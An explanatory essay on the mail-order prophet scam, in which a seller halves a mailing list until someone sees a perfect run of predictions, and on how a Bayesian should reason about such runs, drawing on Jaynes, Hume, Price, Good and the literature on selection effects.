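# The mail-order prophet argument: can a seller of prophecies exploit Bayesian updating?

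## What is the mail-order prophet scheme, and why does it trouble Bayesians?

The mail-order prophet scheme is a swindle in which a seller mails predictions to a large group, telling half of them that something will happen and the other half that it will not. He writes again only to those who received the correct prediction, splits them the same way, and repeats this until a few people have seen an unbroken run of correct predictions. Then he asks them to pay for the next one, though he has no foresight. Writers on probability often tell this as the story of the Baltimore stockbroker, and computer-security researchers know it as the prediction scam.

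The scheme interests epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, because it seems to make trouble for Bayesians. Bayesians hold that belief comes in degrees, that these degrees should behave like probabilities, and that people should revise them on new evidence using a formula called Bayes' rule. A run of correct predictions looks like good evidence that the seller can foresee events, so someone who follows the rule strictly would have to grow more confident in him with every letter.

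In 2026 a critic of Bayesianism posted *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* on Less Wrong, an online forum with many Bayesian members. The critic subscribes to Critical Fallibilism, a philosophy that Elliot Temple developed from Karl Popper's. It rejects degrees of belief and classifies ideas as either refuted or unrefuted. The critic asked Bayesians for their best answer, and a long thread of replies followed.

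### Sixty-four letters

In the Less Wrong version, a Bayesian receives a letter from a firm advertising a new quantitative model. The firm predicts that a stock, XYZ, will be up by the end of the month, and promises six more monthly predictions to prove itself. All of them come true. She does not know that 63 other people got the first letter, and that the firm stopped writing to each of them after a wrong prediction.

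| Letter | People who receive it | Correct predictions each has already seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 32 | 1 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 |

With 64 people on the list, somebody is certain to see six correct predictions in a row, because half of the remaining customers get the right answer in each round, whatever the stock does. Only one customer is left for the seventh letter, so the seller can't send the opposite prediction to anyone else, and the seventh prediction is a coin flip. In the post, it also comes true, by luck. To guarantee seven successes, the firm would have needed 128 names, and in general a guaranteed run of *n* takes a list of 2 to the power *n*.

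The scheme also works when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If nearly everyone expects XYZ to rise and it falls, half the list will still have received the correct prediction, and they will be far more impressed than if the fall had been less surprising.

Time is a bigger obstacle, because at one letter a month the seller has to hold people's attention for half a year. *Predictions about the prediction scam* (Pun, Parsons and colleagues, 2008) describes a way round this. The seller puts all the predictions into a single email, as in a parlay, a bet that pays only if all its predictions are correct. Six events with two possible outcomes each give 64 possible combinations. If he sends each combination to a different person, one of them will get six correct predictions.

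### Where the story comes from

Hans van Maanen, a Dutch science journalist, gives the best history of the scheme in *Letters from a clairvoyant* (2015). The earliest version he found is a short story, "The strange case of the mail order prophet", which the Canadian journalist Antony Ferry published in *Maclean's* magazine on 15 April 1954. In the story, an investment clerk named Ronald Gubbins gets letters from Cristiani, who correctly predicts mayoral elections and a boxing match and then steers him into buying shares in a mine. Ferry's widow knew of no earlier source and remembered only her husband saying that they had talked about it at the newspaper.

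The television series *Alfred Hitchcock Presents* adapted the story for an episode that CBS broadcast on 13 October 1957. Gizmodo's *The Best “Psychic” Scam of All Time* reproduces the speech in which a postal investigator explains the trick. Cristiani wrote to 4,000 people, whittled them down to 125, and collected donations of between $200 and $500 from them, more than $30,000 in all. (The script is off by one, since going from 4,000 to 125 takes five halvings, but the victim boasts of six correct predictions.) The early predictions, of an election and a fight, were both upsets. An ordinary tipster would have backed the favourites, so predicting the upsets made Cristiani look better than predicting a string of coin flips would have, and it took him no extra effort.

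In another twist, the victim steals $15,000 in bonds from his employer, stakes everything on the prophet's last tip, and wins. He retires, while his sceptical colleague, who was right about Cristiani all along, learns the truth from the investigator. The tip was arbitrary, and the victim got lucky. His win doesn't show that his belief in the prophet was reasonable, which is what the Less Wrong question is about.

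Most people who know the scheme know it from *Innumeracy*, the 1988 book by the mathematician John Allen Paulos. In the book, an adviser sends out 32,000 letters. After six rounds, 500 people have seen six correct predictions, and he asks each of them for $500, which would bring in $250,000. Paulos told van Maanen that the idea came up in a chat with friends, one of whom admitted wasting a lot of money on a stock newsletter. He supposed that the basic idea had occurred to many people.

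The story has circulated widely since. RealClearMarkets' *Pundits, Coin Tosses & Typing Monkeys* (2011) tells it about a struggling broker with a list of 10,000 prospects, but calls it "probably apocryphal" and says it resurfaces every few years as though it had just happened. Outlook India's *Sublime Sensex Scam* says instead that people have pulled off versions of it many times. Its own example starts with 2,000 names and promises one reader eleven correct predictions in a row, though guaranteeing a run of eleven takes 2,048 names.

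The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg reports in *Betting On Math*, an extract from his book *How Not to Be Wrong*, that he had often heard the mail-order prophet story told as true but could not find any evidence that it had happened. The nearest thing he found was a 2008 British television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent various horse-racing picks to thousands of people until one of them was convinced that Brown had a foolproof system, and then showed the audience how he had done it. Pun and colleagues, writing in 2008, knew of no electronic version but expected one.

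Real sellers have used the first step of the scheme. Sports Illustrated's *1-900-RIPOFFS* (1991), an investigation of American betting-advice services, reported that the Lombardi Sports Wire of Oceanside, New York, wrote to two groups of its customers before a college football game. It urged one group to take Pitt over Notre Dame in a blowout and the other to take Notre Dame over Pitt. This is known in the trade as "double-siding", and the magazine called it the oldest trick in the handicapper's book. Slate's *Slim Pickings* (2005) describes the same practice among telephone tipsters. But this is a single split, which gives one group a single correct prediction. There seems to be no documented case of a swindler who repeatedly halved a list and then collected money from the people who had received only correct predictions.

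That silence is weaker evidence than it would be for most crimes. Customers who bet illegally rarely go to the police, as both magazines point out, and those who lose may be too embarrassed to speak up. (Ferry's postal superintendent already complains that the victims will not come forward.) Winning customers also have little to report. According to Sports Illustrated's *SCORECARD* (1987), a sportswriter named Mike DeCourcy once called a New Jersey service for a free football pick. The pick won, and a few days later the salesman called back with three "sure winners" to sell. DeCourcy's experience fits double-siding and a lucky guess equally well.

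Ellenberg also describes a legal practice that resembles the scheme, called incubation. Investment companies often start many funds privately, then open only the successful ones to the public, with their excellent records. Once outsiders can buy them, these funds perform about as well as the median fund. The buyers have not seen the funds that failed, though no one has lied to them and the managers may believe in their own skill.

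### Bayes' rule in odds form

To see why a run of successes should move a Bayesian at all, it is easiest to write her rule in terms of odds. Suppose she is weighing two hypotheses. Her prior is the probability she gives a hypothesis before she sees the evidence, and the ratio of the two priors is her prior odds. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability that the evidence would turn up if that hypothesis were true. Divide one likelihood by the other and the result is the Bayes factor. Then:

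posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The posterior odds are the odds she should hold once the evidence is in.

A bag holds ten coins, nine of them fair and one with heads on both sides. Someone draws a coin without looking, tosses it three times, and gets three heads. The prior odds that it is the two-headed coin are 1 to 9. The likelihood of three heads is 1 for the two-headed coin and 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 for a fair coin, so the Bayes factor is 8. The posterior odds are 8 to 9, a probability of 8/17 or about 47 percent. One more head would double the odds to 16 to 9, or about 64 percent. A single tail would reduce the probability to zero, because a two-headed coin cannot land tails.

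The rule governs only the step from prior to posterior. In the coin example, the contents of the bag determine the prior. Nothing comparable determines the prior for a stranger's letter, so two people may start with very different ones.

### The challenge

The same reasoning applies to the seller as to the coin. One hypothesis is that he is a genuine predictor, who can foresee the outcomes and, for simplicity, is always right. The other is that he is guessing. Six correct predictions are certain if he is a genuine predictor and have a probability of 1/64 if he is guessing. The Bayes factor is therefore 64, so six successes multiply the odds of foresight over guessing by 64.

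How much that matters depends on the prior, which here is what the customer believes after the first letter arrives but before she learns whether its prediction was right. Suppose she is very sceptical and gives foresight one chance in a million. Six correct predictions raise that to about one in 15,600, and ten raise it to about one in a thousand. After twenty, the Bayes factor passes a million and she thinks it slightly more likely than not that he can foresee the market. After thirty, she is more than 99.9 percent sure. A more trusting customer, who starts at one in a hundred, reaches 39 percent after six correct predictions and 56 percent after seven.

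On this reckoning, scepticism only delays her being convinced. However low her prior, as long as it is above zero, a long enough run of correct predictions will convince her, even though the seller never knew anything about XYZ.

The poster's intuition was that a Bayesian should believe in the firm, though anyone who has read the set-up knows that this belief would be false. A careful person's false belief is not a serious objection by itself, because any method of learning from uncertain evidence will sometimes go wrong, as when a fair coin lands heads six times in a row. The scheme is more awkward because the seller can arrange in advance for somebody to receive misleading evidence, for the price of some postage, and he intends to charge for the result. If Bayes' rule required people to believe him, and believing him made it sensible to pay, he could live off people precisely because they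 reason as Bayesians recommend.

The scheme challenges Bayesianism as a philosophy of rationality. The Less Wrong essay *Against strong bayesianism* separates this philosophy, which holds that Bayesianism defines an ideal of rationality, from Bayesian statistical methods, which a researcher may use wherever they work well. A statistician can say that the model left something out, but someone who regards Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning has to explain, using that rule, what the customer should have done.

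In the 2026 question, the customer has "no prior knowledge of the scam" and no contact with the people who received wrong predictions, so she can neither recognise the trick nor discover it by asking around. The question is whether a Bayesian, "strictly adhering to Bayesian Epistemology", should believe that the predictions are legitimate. It does not specify what else she knows, so she might have a lifetime's experience of unsolicited mail or might never have met a dishonest person. Nor does it restrict her to two explanations, foresight and guessing, although the calculation that produced the factor of 64 includes only those two.

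### Three versions that are easy to confuse

People who discuss prophets for hire tend to mix up three complaints that need different answers: the seller hides his misses, he is paid only when he is right, and his prophecies are too vague to be wrong.

Vagueness is a fault in the prophecy itself. Suppose the firm had written that XYZ was entering a testing month. Either a rise or a fall would fit, since the company could be said to have passed or failed the test. Such a prophecy is unfalsifiable, meaning that people would count it as fulfilled, or at least not refuted, whatever happened. Someone selling these prophecies doesn't need to split his mailing list, because no outcome would count as a miss.

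Under a pay-if-right contract, the customer pays, or keeps paying, only if the prophecy comes true. Such offers are much older than Ferry's story. In *The Seven Curses of London* (1869), James Greenwood collected the advertisements of "turf prophets" who sold racing tips by post. One of them, in Leicester Square, offered to telegraph his latest information free to anyone who would "pay me honourably from winnings". Others asked for a few stamps and the promise of a present later.

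A money-back guarantee has much the same effect as the mail-order scheme, provided that the seller honours it. The *Auckland Star*'s *TIPSTER* (1940) reports the conviction of Raymond Dennison, aged 24, who by his own admission sent out 1,000 circulars a week and got about 20 replies. For £1 he would name a horse specially "set" for a race, with a full refund if it failed to return a dividend. He admitted to a detective that he had refunded nothing. His lawyer said that the losing customers had agreed to leave their pound on for another race. The magistrate fined him £30 and ordered him out of the country. In the United States half a century later, Sports Illustrated found a tipster promising that callers to his $25 line would pay nothing if his pick lost, though the telephone company charged for such calls automatically. Both men broke their promise, which makes them ordinary cheats. A seller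 who keeps the promise is a harder case, because he can profit without showing anyone a run of correct predictions, by charging only for the half of his guesses that turn out right.

In the mail-order prophet scheme proper, the seller hides his misses from the customer. His predictions are specific, and she can look up the price to see whether XYZ closed the month up. He demands payment before the next prediction, so she does not pay by results. Every fact she has is true, but she cannot check his whole record.

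A seller can also hide misses without splitting a list, by lying about them. Stu Feiner, a New York tipster, let Sports Illustrated monitor his picks for four weeks, and he went 19–32. In a week when the magazine had him at 3–11, one of his salesmen told its reporter, who was calling anonymously, that the company had gone 3–0. The magazine could expose the discrepancy by tracking his picks, and a suspicious customer could have done the same. Keeping a tally wouldn't help her expose the mail-order prophet, because it would agree with everything he tells her. In the 64-person version, the firm makes 126 predictions over the first six rounds and 63 are right, but she has seen only six of the 126, all correct.

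## What should a Bayesian believe after a run of correct predictions?

The sceptical customer became almost certain that the seller had foresight after thirty correct predictions because the calculation included only one other explanation, luck. A real customer would also consider that the seller might post his letters late under a false postmark, or pick a thinly traded stock whose price he can push in the direction he predicted.

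Suppose she gives a prior of one in a thousand to the hypothesis that he is using a trick. Tricks can go wrong, so suppose a trickster would manage an unbroken run only one time in ten, however long the run. A genuine predictor still has a prior of one in a million and is always right. The rest of the prior probability goes to luck, which gives each prediction a one-half chance of being correct.

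| Correct predictions | Foresight, if luck is the only rival | Foresight, with the trick included | Trick | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.006% | 0.006% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 51% | 0.98% | 98% | 0.9% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 0.99% | 99% | 0.001% |

After twenty correct predictions, the prior times the likelihood, in millionths, is 1 for foresight, 100 for the trick (a thousandth times a tenth), and about 0.95 for luck. The total is roughly 102, so the posterior probability of foresight is a little under 1 percent.

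After six letters the trick makes almost no difference, because luck is still by far the best explanation. For a run as short as the one in the Less Wrong question, a low prior for foresight is enough to protect her. The trick matters later, when it becomes more probable than luck at the fourteenth letter. From then on, it gains nearly all the probability that luck loses.

Belief in foresight can never rise above 1 in 101, or 0.99 percent. A long run is strong evidence against luck, but a trickster would produce it too, so it does not help her to tell him from a prophet. The odds of foresight against trickery are 1 to 100 after six letters, and they are 1 to 100 after six thousand. If *g* is the prior for a genuine predictor, *t* the prior for a trick and *c* the chance that the trick produces the run, her belief in foresight can approach but not pass

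*g* / (*g* + *t* × *c*)

This ceiling depends on *c* staying the same as the run gets longer. The trick of halving a mailing list does not obviously meet this condition, because any one person on a list of 64 has only a 1 in 64 chance of receiving six correct predictions, the same as if the seller were guessing. Whether the size of the mailing matters is a separate question.

### Mrs Stewart's cards

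The physicist E. T. Jaynes gave the standard version of this reply in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2003), a chapter of his textbook *Probability Theory*. The section *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers* discusses telepathy tests that the mathematician S. G. Soal and Frederick Bateman reported in 1954. Gloria Stewart tried to guess which of five cards another person had in mind. By chance she should have been right 20 percent of the time, or about 7,420 times in 37,100 trials, with a standard deviation of 77. Soal and Bateman reported 9,410 correct guesses, or 25.4 percent.

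Mrs Stewart's score was 25.8 standard deviations above chance. Jaynes compared chance alone with the hypothesis that she was telepathic to exactly the degree her score indicated. The Bayes factor in favour of telepathy is about 10^136. Unless someone's prior for telepathy was extremely low, their posterior probability would start with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

Jaynes still did not believe it. He had left out the other ways such a report could arise, and he thought one could list perhaps a hundred of them. The records might contain mistakes, Mrs Stewart might have been amusing herself with a little mirror that the experimenters hadn't noticed, the experimenters might have left out her bad days, or someone might have faked the whole thing. The Less Wrong essay *miracles and why not to believe them* adds badly shuffled cards to the list. Jaynes called all of these "deception",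 whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

If deception would produce the reported scores about as often as telepathy would, the likelihoods cancel. Telepathy can then end up more probable than deception only if its prior exceeds the combined prior of all the possible deceptions. Jaynes considered each deception more probable than telepathy, so he concluded that this kind of experiment could never convince him, however high the score.

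He added that sensational results have the opposite of their intended effect, because the less likely the results are by chance, the more readers suspect deception. This is slightly too strong, since belief in foresight also rises in the letters example. Between the sixth letter and the thirtieth, it goes from 0.006 percent to 0.99 percent, while belief in a trick goes from 0.6 percent to 99 percent.

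The first proof of fraud by Soal concerned an earlier subject, Basil Shackleton. Scott (1988), in *S.G. Soal*, recounts how parapsychologists held up the Shackleton tests as a model, with witnesses at the sessions and copies of the score sheets posted to a Cambridge philosopher. A participant, Mrs Albert, had reported seeing Soal change ones into fours and fives. Scott and a colleague, P. Haskell, found statistical traces of such changes in three of the forty sittings. In 1978 Betty Markwick showed that Soal's supposedly random targets repeated sequences from earlier sessions, often with extra digits inserted, and that these extra digits were nearly always hits.

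In 2000 Donald West of the Society for Psychical Research asked Markwick to help him go through Mrs Stewart's records. West describes the results in Psi Encyclopedia's *Samuel George Soal*. Most of the score sheets and nearly all the guess sheets were altered copies, some with crude imitations of the witnesses' signatures. When Bateman saw one copy, he said his signature on it was forged. On the sheets that Markwick took to be originals, some of the digits that produced hits had odd ink or alignment. She suggested that Soal had swapped in false guess sheets and altered targets he had left easy to change. Nobody caught him doing this with Mrs Stewart, but West considers it impossible to trust any of her results.

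The psychologist C. E. M. Hansel proposed the first detailed theory of the fraud, which was that the people looking at the cards had been switching them. Scott concedes that Soal showed this could not explain all the results. A reader who then dismissed deception altogether would have overlooked the other ninety-nine possibilities on Jaynes's list.

A surprising score can also arise without cheating. Soal collected more than 120,000 guesses that showed nothing. At a colleague's urging, he scored them again against the card before and the card after, and two people stood out, Shackleton and Mrs Stewart. Diaconis (1978), a statistician's review of such research, calls this problem "multiple end points" and discusses it alongside cheating. But rescoring old data can't explain Mrs Stewart's 9,410 hits, which came from new tests done afterward.

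One exposed fraud does not show that such doubts are always justified. Jaynes points out that when the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace was young, educated people dismissed reports of stones falling from the sky. Their doubt was perhaps reasonable, but it was wrong, and they changed their minds after a fall at L'Aigle in 1803 left fragments that French scientists could examine.

### Hume, Price and the lottery ticket

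Philosophers argued about the same problem in the eighteenth century, in connection with miracles. David Hume wrote in "Of Miracles" (1748) that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be more miraculous for the testimony to be false than for the event to have happened. In the notation above, *g* must be greater than *t* × *c*, which means the miracle must be more probable than there being no miracle and a witness reporting one anyway.

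Richard Price, the Welsh minister who had prepared Thomas Bayes's essay for publication, answered Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He pointed out that people believe reports of very improbable events all the time. When a newspaper prints the winning lottery number, readers rightly believe it, even though the odds against that number were enormous. Price also argued that no amount of uniform experience can reduce the probability of an exception to zero.

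Price's example is sound, but it does not help the seller of prophecies. Suppose a lottery has 10,000 tickets and a newspaper prints the wrong winning number one time in a hundred. If it prints 4,217, the probability that 4,217 won is 99 percent. The ticket's chance of winning was tiny, but so was the chance that a misprint would produce that number, because it could have produced any of 9,999 wrong numbers.

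Now suppose that a stranger says his own ticket won and offers to sell it. If one in a hundred people with losing tickets would tell this lie, there are about a hundred liars for every winner, so the probability that he is telling the truth is about 1 percent. A misprint could show any number, but a liar selling his ticket will always name the number on it. Similarly, a mail-order prophet who is cheating will try to show a perfect record.

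### How many letters would it take?

All of this depends on the priors, and a figure like one in a million can seem arbitrary. The statistician I. J. Good proposed a way to find your prior, which he called the device of imaginary results. You imagine evidence for a hypothesis, ask how much of it would leave you undecided, and use Bayes' rule to work backwards to your prior, rather than estimating the probability directly.

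Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, discuss an example that Good gave in 1950. Someone correctly guesses a series of random digits from 0 to 9, and each success multiplies the odds of extrasensory perception by ten. If you would still think it less likely than not after three successes, but more likely than not after twenty, your prior odds must be between 1 in 10²⁰ and 1 in 1,000. Jaynes put his own prior odds at about 1 in 10¹⁰, so ten correct digits would have left him undecided.

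Each correct letter only doubles the odds of foresight over luck. A customer who would be undecided after twenty letters has a prior for foresight of about one in a million, while Jaynes would have needed 33 or 34 letters to be undecided. If she insists that no number would be enough, her prior may be zero, which *Queer uses for probability theory* rejects as too dogmatic because no evidence could ever change it. More likely, she is thinking of tricks. This way of finding her prior works only if she imagines that tricks are impossible and that luck and foresight are the only explanations. Once she allows for tricks again, she can have a prior above zero and still not be convinced by any run of letters.

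*Synthetic Priors* (2026) applies a closely related principle from Good, that a prior should correspond to the result of an imaginary past experiment. Under this principle, a customer with a prior of one in a million reasons as though she had dealt with a million such sellers and found one prophet among them.

### Why is he selling tips by post?

Many people who received the letters would ask why someone who can foresee stock prices doesn't trade on his predictions. If he started with $1,000, could find people to take even-money bets, and staked everything each time, he would have $64,000 after six predictions and more than $1 billion after twenty. A customer who believes he has this ability must also believe that he would ask her for a few hundred dollars when he could have made a billion by betting.

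This is a good argument, and it applies before any prediction has come true, because the letter itself is evidence. Suppose she thinks that prophets and tricksters are equally common, and that a trickster would write to strangers one time in two but a prophet only one time in a thousand. When the first letter arrives, the odds that the seller is a trickster rather than a prophet go from even to 500 to 1. The priors in these examples already take the first letter into account, so she should not count the seller's decision to sell prophecies by mail as new evidence each time he writes.

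If luck is the only other explanation, though, the argument only delays her belief in foresight. Suppose it lowers her prior for foresight from one in a million to one in a billion. She will still reach even odds, but after thirty letters instead of twenty. If she also allows for a trick, the argument lowers the ceiling on her probability for foresight from about 1 percent to about 0.001 percent.

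It also works better against some sellers than others. A forecaster who is right 55 percent of the time might have too little money to live on his trading profits, so he could sensibly prefer a steady income from subscriptions. His employer might forbid him to trade. Some useful predictions, such as the course of one patient's illness, can't be bet on in any market. These excuses are much less convincing from someone who is never wrong about a stock, because his winnings would grow so quickly that it would hardly matter how little he started with.

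### Were the priors chosen to give this answer?

Held and colleagues note that some statisticians consider running Bayes' rule backwards a kind of cheating, because people could pick whatever prior leads to the conclusion they want, though others reply that people need not do this. The same complaint applies to the figures for the letters. One in a million, one in a thousand and one in ten are round numbers, and together they give a comfortable result for Bayesians. Here is how the ceiling changes with different figures.

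| Prior for a genuine predictor | Prior for a trick | Chance that the trick produces the run | Ceiling on belief in foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 0.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 99% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 99% |

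The 1 percent ceiling therefore depends on the choice of priors. With others it can be almost anywhere, and a ceiling of 99 percent offers no useful protection. The trusting customer, who gave foresight one chance in a hundred, is about 99 percent sure of it after twenty letters, even if she gave a trick one chance in a thousand.

If the trick works equally well for long runs and short ones, the recipient cannot use more letters to settle whether the seller is a prophet or a cheat. Her conclusion depends on how likely she thought each was at the outset. If the trick works one time in ten, she can end up thinking foresight more likely than not only if she initially believes that letters like this come from infallible prophets at least a tenth as often as from tricksters.

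That is much easier to judge than any of the three numbers alone. Raymond Dennison, the Lombardi Sports Wire and Stu Feiner's salesmen all deceived their customers, and nobody has documented a tipster who was never wrong. One in a thousand is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance that an unsolicited letter leading up to a request for money is a trick. A higher estimate would only lower the ceiling. A customer who has never thought of any trick has a different problem, because she may have no estimate to use.

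The result depends on two other assumptions. One is that the trick never fails. If it instead has a one-in-twenty chance of failing at each letter, and the priors are unchanged, the probability of foresight is no longer capped. Foresight becomes more probable than the trick after about 135 correct letters, which would take more than eleven years at one letter a month.

The other assumption is that a genuine predictor is always right. Suppose instead that he gets 90 percent of his predictions right. He would have only a 12 percent chance of twenty successes in a row, so after such a run her belief that he is genuine would be about 0.12 percent instead of 0.98 percent. Her belief would fall further as the run continued. If a forecaster has ordinary human skill, a long enough perfect record is a reason to be suspicious of him.

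A real prophet could still convince her, but he would have to make cheating harder instead of sending more letters. If she chose the stock herself at the last minute, and a friend kept the sealed prediction, she might cut the trick's chance of success from one in ten to one in 100,000. That would raise the ceiling from 1 percent to 99 percent.

Jaynes once had to do something similar. He and G. L. Bretthorst had developed a Bayesian method of estimating the frequencies in a signal that improved the resolution by orders of magnitude. Jaynes thought that people would have believed them at once if they had claimed an improvement of 50 percent. Instead, other researchers thought it more likely that the two were charlatans than that the claim was true. Jaynes and Bretthorst gave away their programs so that doubters could test the method on data of their own choosing, and researchers eventually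 accepted it.

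## Does it matter that somebody was bound to win?

A common reply is that the run of correct predictions is only a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observer sees only some of the cases. On this view, with 64 names on the list, somebody was bound to see six correct predictions, so nobody should be impressed by them. ChristianKl, a commenter on *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?*, called the mechanism survivorship bias.

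This explains how the seller can be sure of having somebody to ask for money, but not what that person should believe. Her evidence is that six predictions sent to her came true, and under Bayes' rule she has to ask how probable that was on each hypothesis. Any one recipient on a list of 64 has a 1 in 64 chance of a perfect run, whether the seller is halving the list or guessing honestly. Six successes therefore multiply the odds of foresight over the halving trick by 64, the same factor as for foresight over luck.

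ChristianKl compared the scheme to the risk of nuclear war. Decades without a nuclear war may be weak evidence of safety, because if a war had killed everyone, nobody would be around to notice. The customer's case is different because the 63 people who got wrong predictions are still alive, and she would have known if she had been one of them.

### Counting the first letter

The length of the list affects how likely she was to get a letter in the first place. Suppose the seller picks names at random from a city of *M* people. A swindler who writes to 64 of them has a 64/*M* chance of including her, and then a 1/64 chance of sending her six correct predictions, so the probability of both is 1/*M*. A genuine predictor who writes to *k* people has a *k*/*M* chance of including her, and everyone he writes to sees a perfect run. The Bayes factor in favour of foresight is therefore *k*.

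Here are the figures for a city of 64,000 people.

| Seller | Chance that he writes to her | Chance that six predictions are then right | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swindler, 64 names | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64,000 |
| Honest guesser, 64 names | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 64,000 |
| Genuine predictor, 1 name | 1 in 64,000 | Certain | 1 in 64,000 |
| Genuine predictor, 64 names | 1 in 1,000 | Certain | 1 in 1,000 |

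If a genuine predictor would write to only one person, the letters as a whole give the recipient no reason to favour the idea that the sender is genuine over the idea that he is a swindler. If a genuine predictor would write to 64 people, the letters multiply the odds that the sender is genuine rather than a swindler by 64.

This is consistent with the earlier factor of 64, which applied to her prior after the first letter had arrived. A predictor who writes to one person is 64 times less likely to reach her than a swindler who writes to 64 people. Her odds that the sender has foresight should therefore fall by a factor of 64 when the first letter arrives, then rise by the same factor after the six successes. She would be wrong to start with her odds from before any letter came and apply only the increase.

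Real swindlers may have lists longer than 64 names. The adviser in *Innumeracy* wrote to 32,000 people and had 500 left after six rounds, so a given resident was 500 times as likely to see a perfect run from him as from a swindler with 64 names. The Bayes factor for foresight is the number of people a genuine predictor would write to, divided by the number of perfect runs the swindler would produce. If the predictor would write to 64 people and the swindler is this adviser, the factor is 64/500, or about one eighth, so six successes out of six would make foresight less likely than it was before the first letter.

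It is hard to choose *k* because nobody has a record of how genuine predictors advertise. A man who could foresee stock prices might tell one friend or write to the whole city. If she is unsure, she should average over the possible values of *k*. An even chance of 1 or 64 gives a Bayes factor of 32.5, almost all of which comes from the possibility of a mass mailing.

A longer run of successes does not change the calculation if the swindler writes to enough people to guarantee that one of them sees it. Ten successes take 1,024 names, which makes him more likely to reach her but makes each recipient less likely to see a perfect run, and the two effects cancel. But guaranteeing 33 successes would take about 8.6 billion names, more than the world's population. Beyond that point, each further success doubles the odds of foresight over this trick, so the trick does not permanently limit those odds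 as a more reliable one would.

Another commenter on *Is Bayesianism Susceptible to the Mail-Order Prophet Scam?* argued that if people's priors for foresight are low enough, convincing them may take a run of correct predictions so long that all the Bayesians in the world would not be enough to produce one victim. Jaynes's prior odds were that low. He would have needed to see 34 successes, and a seller would need 17 billion names to guarantee that one person saw them all.

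### The winner and the newspaper readers

Suppose a local newspaper reports only that somebody in the city has received six correct predictions from a stranger. Readers learn that there was at least one perfect run. A swindler who started with 64 names was certain to produce one, and so was a genuine predictor, however many people he wrote to, so the report gives readers no reason to favour either explanation.

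Learning that somebody saw a perfect run gives readers a reason to doubt that the seller was honestly guessing. If a guesser sends the same six predictions to everyone on his list, there is only a 1 in 64 chance that anybody will see a perfect run. The table shows the Bayes factors for the winner and for the readers, assuming that each kind of seller writes to 64 people.

| Comparison | Winner | Newspaper readers |
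|---|---|---|
| Genuine predictor against swindler | 64 | 1 |
| Genuine predictor against honest guesser | 64 | 64 |
| Swindler against honest guesser | 1 | 64 |

"Just a selection effect" would be the right explanation of the winner's run for a newspaper reader, but not for the winner herself.

*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) uses a simpler example of the same difference, adapted from Ruth Weintraub. Someone tosses a fair coin, and three people each see a red or green light. If the coin lands heads, one person sees red and two see green. If it lands tails, two see red and one sees green. A person who sees red should think tails twice as likely as heads. But someone who hears only that at least one person saw red has learned nothing about the coin, because at least one person sees red however it lands.

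It may seem odd that the winner and the readers disagree when the newspaper story is about her. Suppose a reporter decides to interview one person with a perfect run, choosing at random if there are several, and he phones her. If the seller was a genuine predictor with 64 names, all 64 people had perfect runs, and she had a 1 in 64 chance of getting the call. If he was a swindler, she was the only candidate. The call is therefore 64 times as likely if he was a swindler. This cancels the factor of 64 from her run, and she now agrees with the readers.

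If her brother had been asking about her letters from the start, he would have heard about a wrong prediction too, so his Bayes factor would instead be 64, the same as hers before the call.

### The inverse gambler's fallacy

The winner might go further and reason that six successes in a row are so unlikely that the seller must have written to a great many people. The philosopher Ian Hacking (1987) called this reasoning the inverse gambler's fallacy. In his example, an onlooker asks a gambler whether the next roll of the dice is the first of the evening. The gambler asks to see the roll first. It comes up double six, and he concludes that there have probably been many rolls already. But earlier rolls do not make a double six any more likely on this one.

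Hacking was objecting to an argument about cosmology. Physicists have found that a universe with laws like ours would be very unlikely to support life. If there are many universes with different conditions, it is much less surprising that one of them does, so some people take the existence of life as evidence for a multiverse. Roger White extended Hacking's objection in 2000, arguing that other universes make it more likely that some universe contains life, but no more likely that this one does.

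White relied on the requirement of total evidence, the principle that people should use everything they know instead of a weaker statement that follows from it. Suppose White feels sick, and someone suggests that Adam got drunk last night. If White knew only that somebody was sick, that might be evidence that Adam got drunk, but White knows that he himself is the sick person, which isn't evidence about Adam. Draper, Draper and Pust later defended White's objection with their own analysis of total evidence in *Probabilistic Arguments for Multiple Universes* (2007).

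Isaacs and colleagues accept the requirement but not White's conclusion. Unlike the onlooker, who picks out a roll, people do not pick out a universe and then check whether it contains life. Someone living in a multiverse cannot tell which universe is his, so the chance that a particular universe would contain life doesn't settle how probable it was that *his* would. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, also rejects the charge of fallacy and argues that what matters is the procedure that selects a universe for observation.

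There is no agreed way to handle evidence about one's own place in the world, so Isaacs and colleagues tried three rules. Compartmentalized Conditionalization uses the probability that anyone at all has your evidence. Self-Indication uses the number of people you would expect to have it, and Self-Sampling uses the proportion of all observers you would expect to have it. They applied these rules to a choice between one universe and four, giving each universe a one in ten chance of containing an observer. The odds of the multiverse rose by a factor of about 3.8 under the first rule, 4 under the second and 3.4 under the third. They also proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, any reasonable rule will favour a multiverse over a single universe if the multiverse is small enough and life is rare enough.

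Both sides of the dispute still agree that a longer list makes it more likely that somebody will see a perfect run, and that the winner must use the more specific fact that the run was hers. Once she has received the first letter, the length of the list doesn't affect her chance of six successes, just as the number of earlier rolls doesn't affect the current one. If she infers a long list from her run alone, she is making the gambler's mistake.

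However, she can treat the first letter as evidence of a long list. In a 2003 postscript, White said that an observation supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it more likely that *I* would make that observation. A longer list makes it more likely that she would get a letter, so the letter meets this condition.

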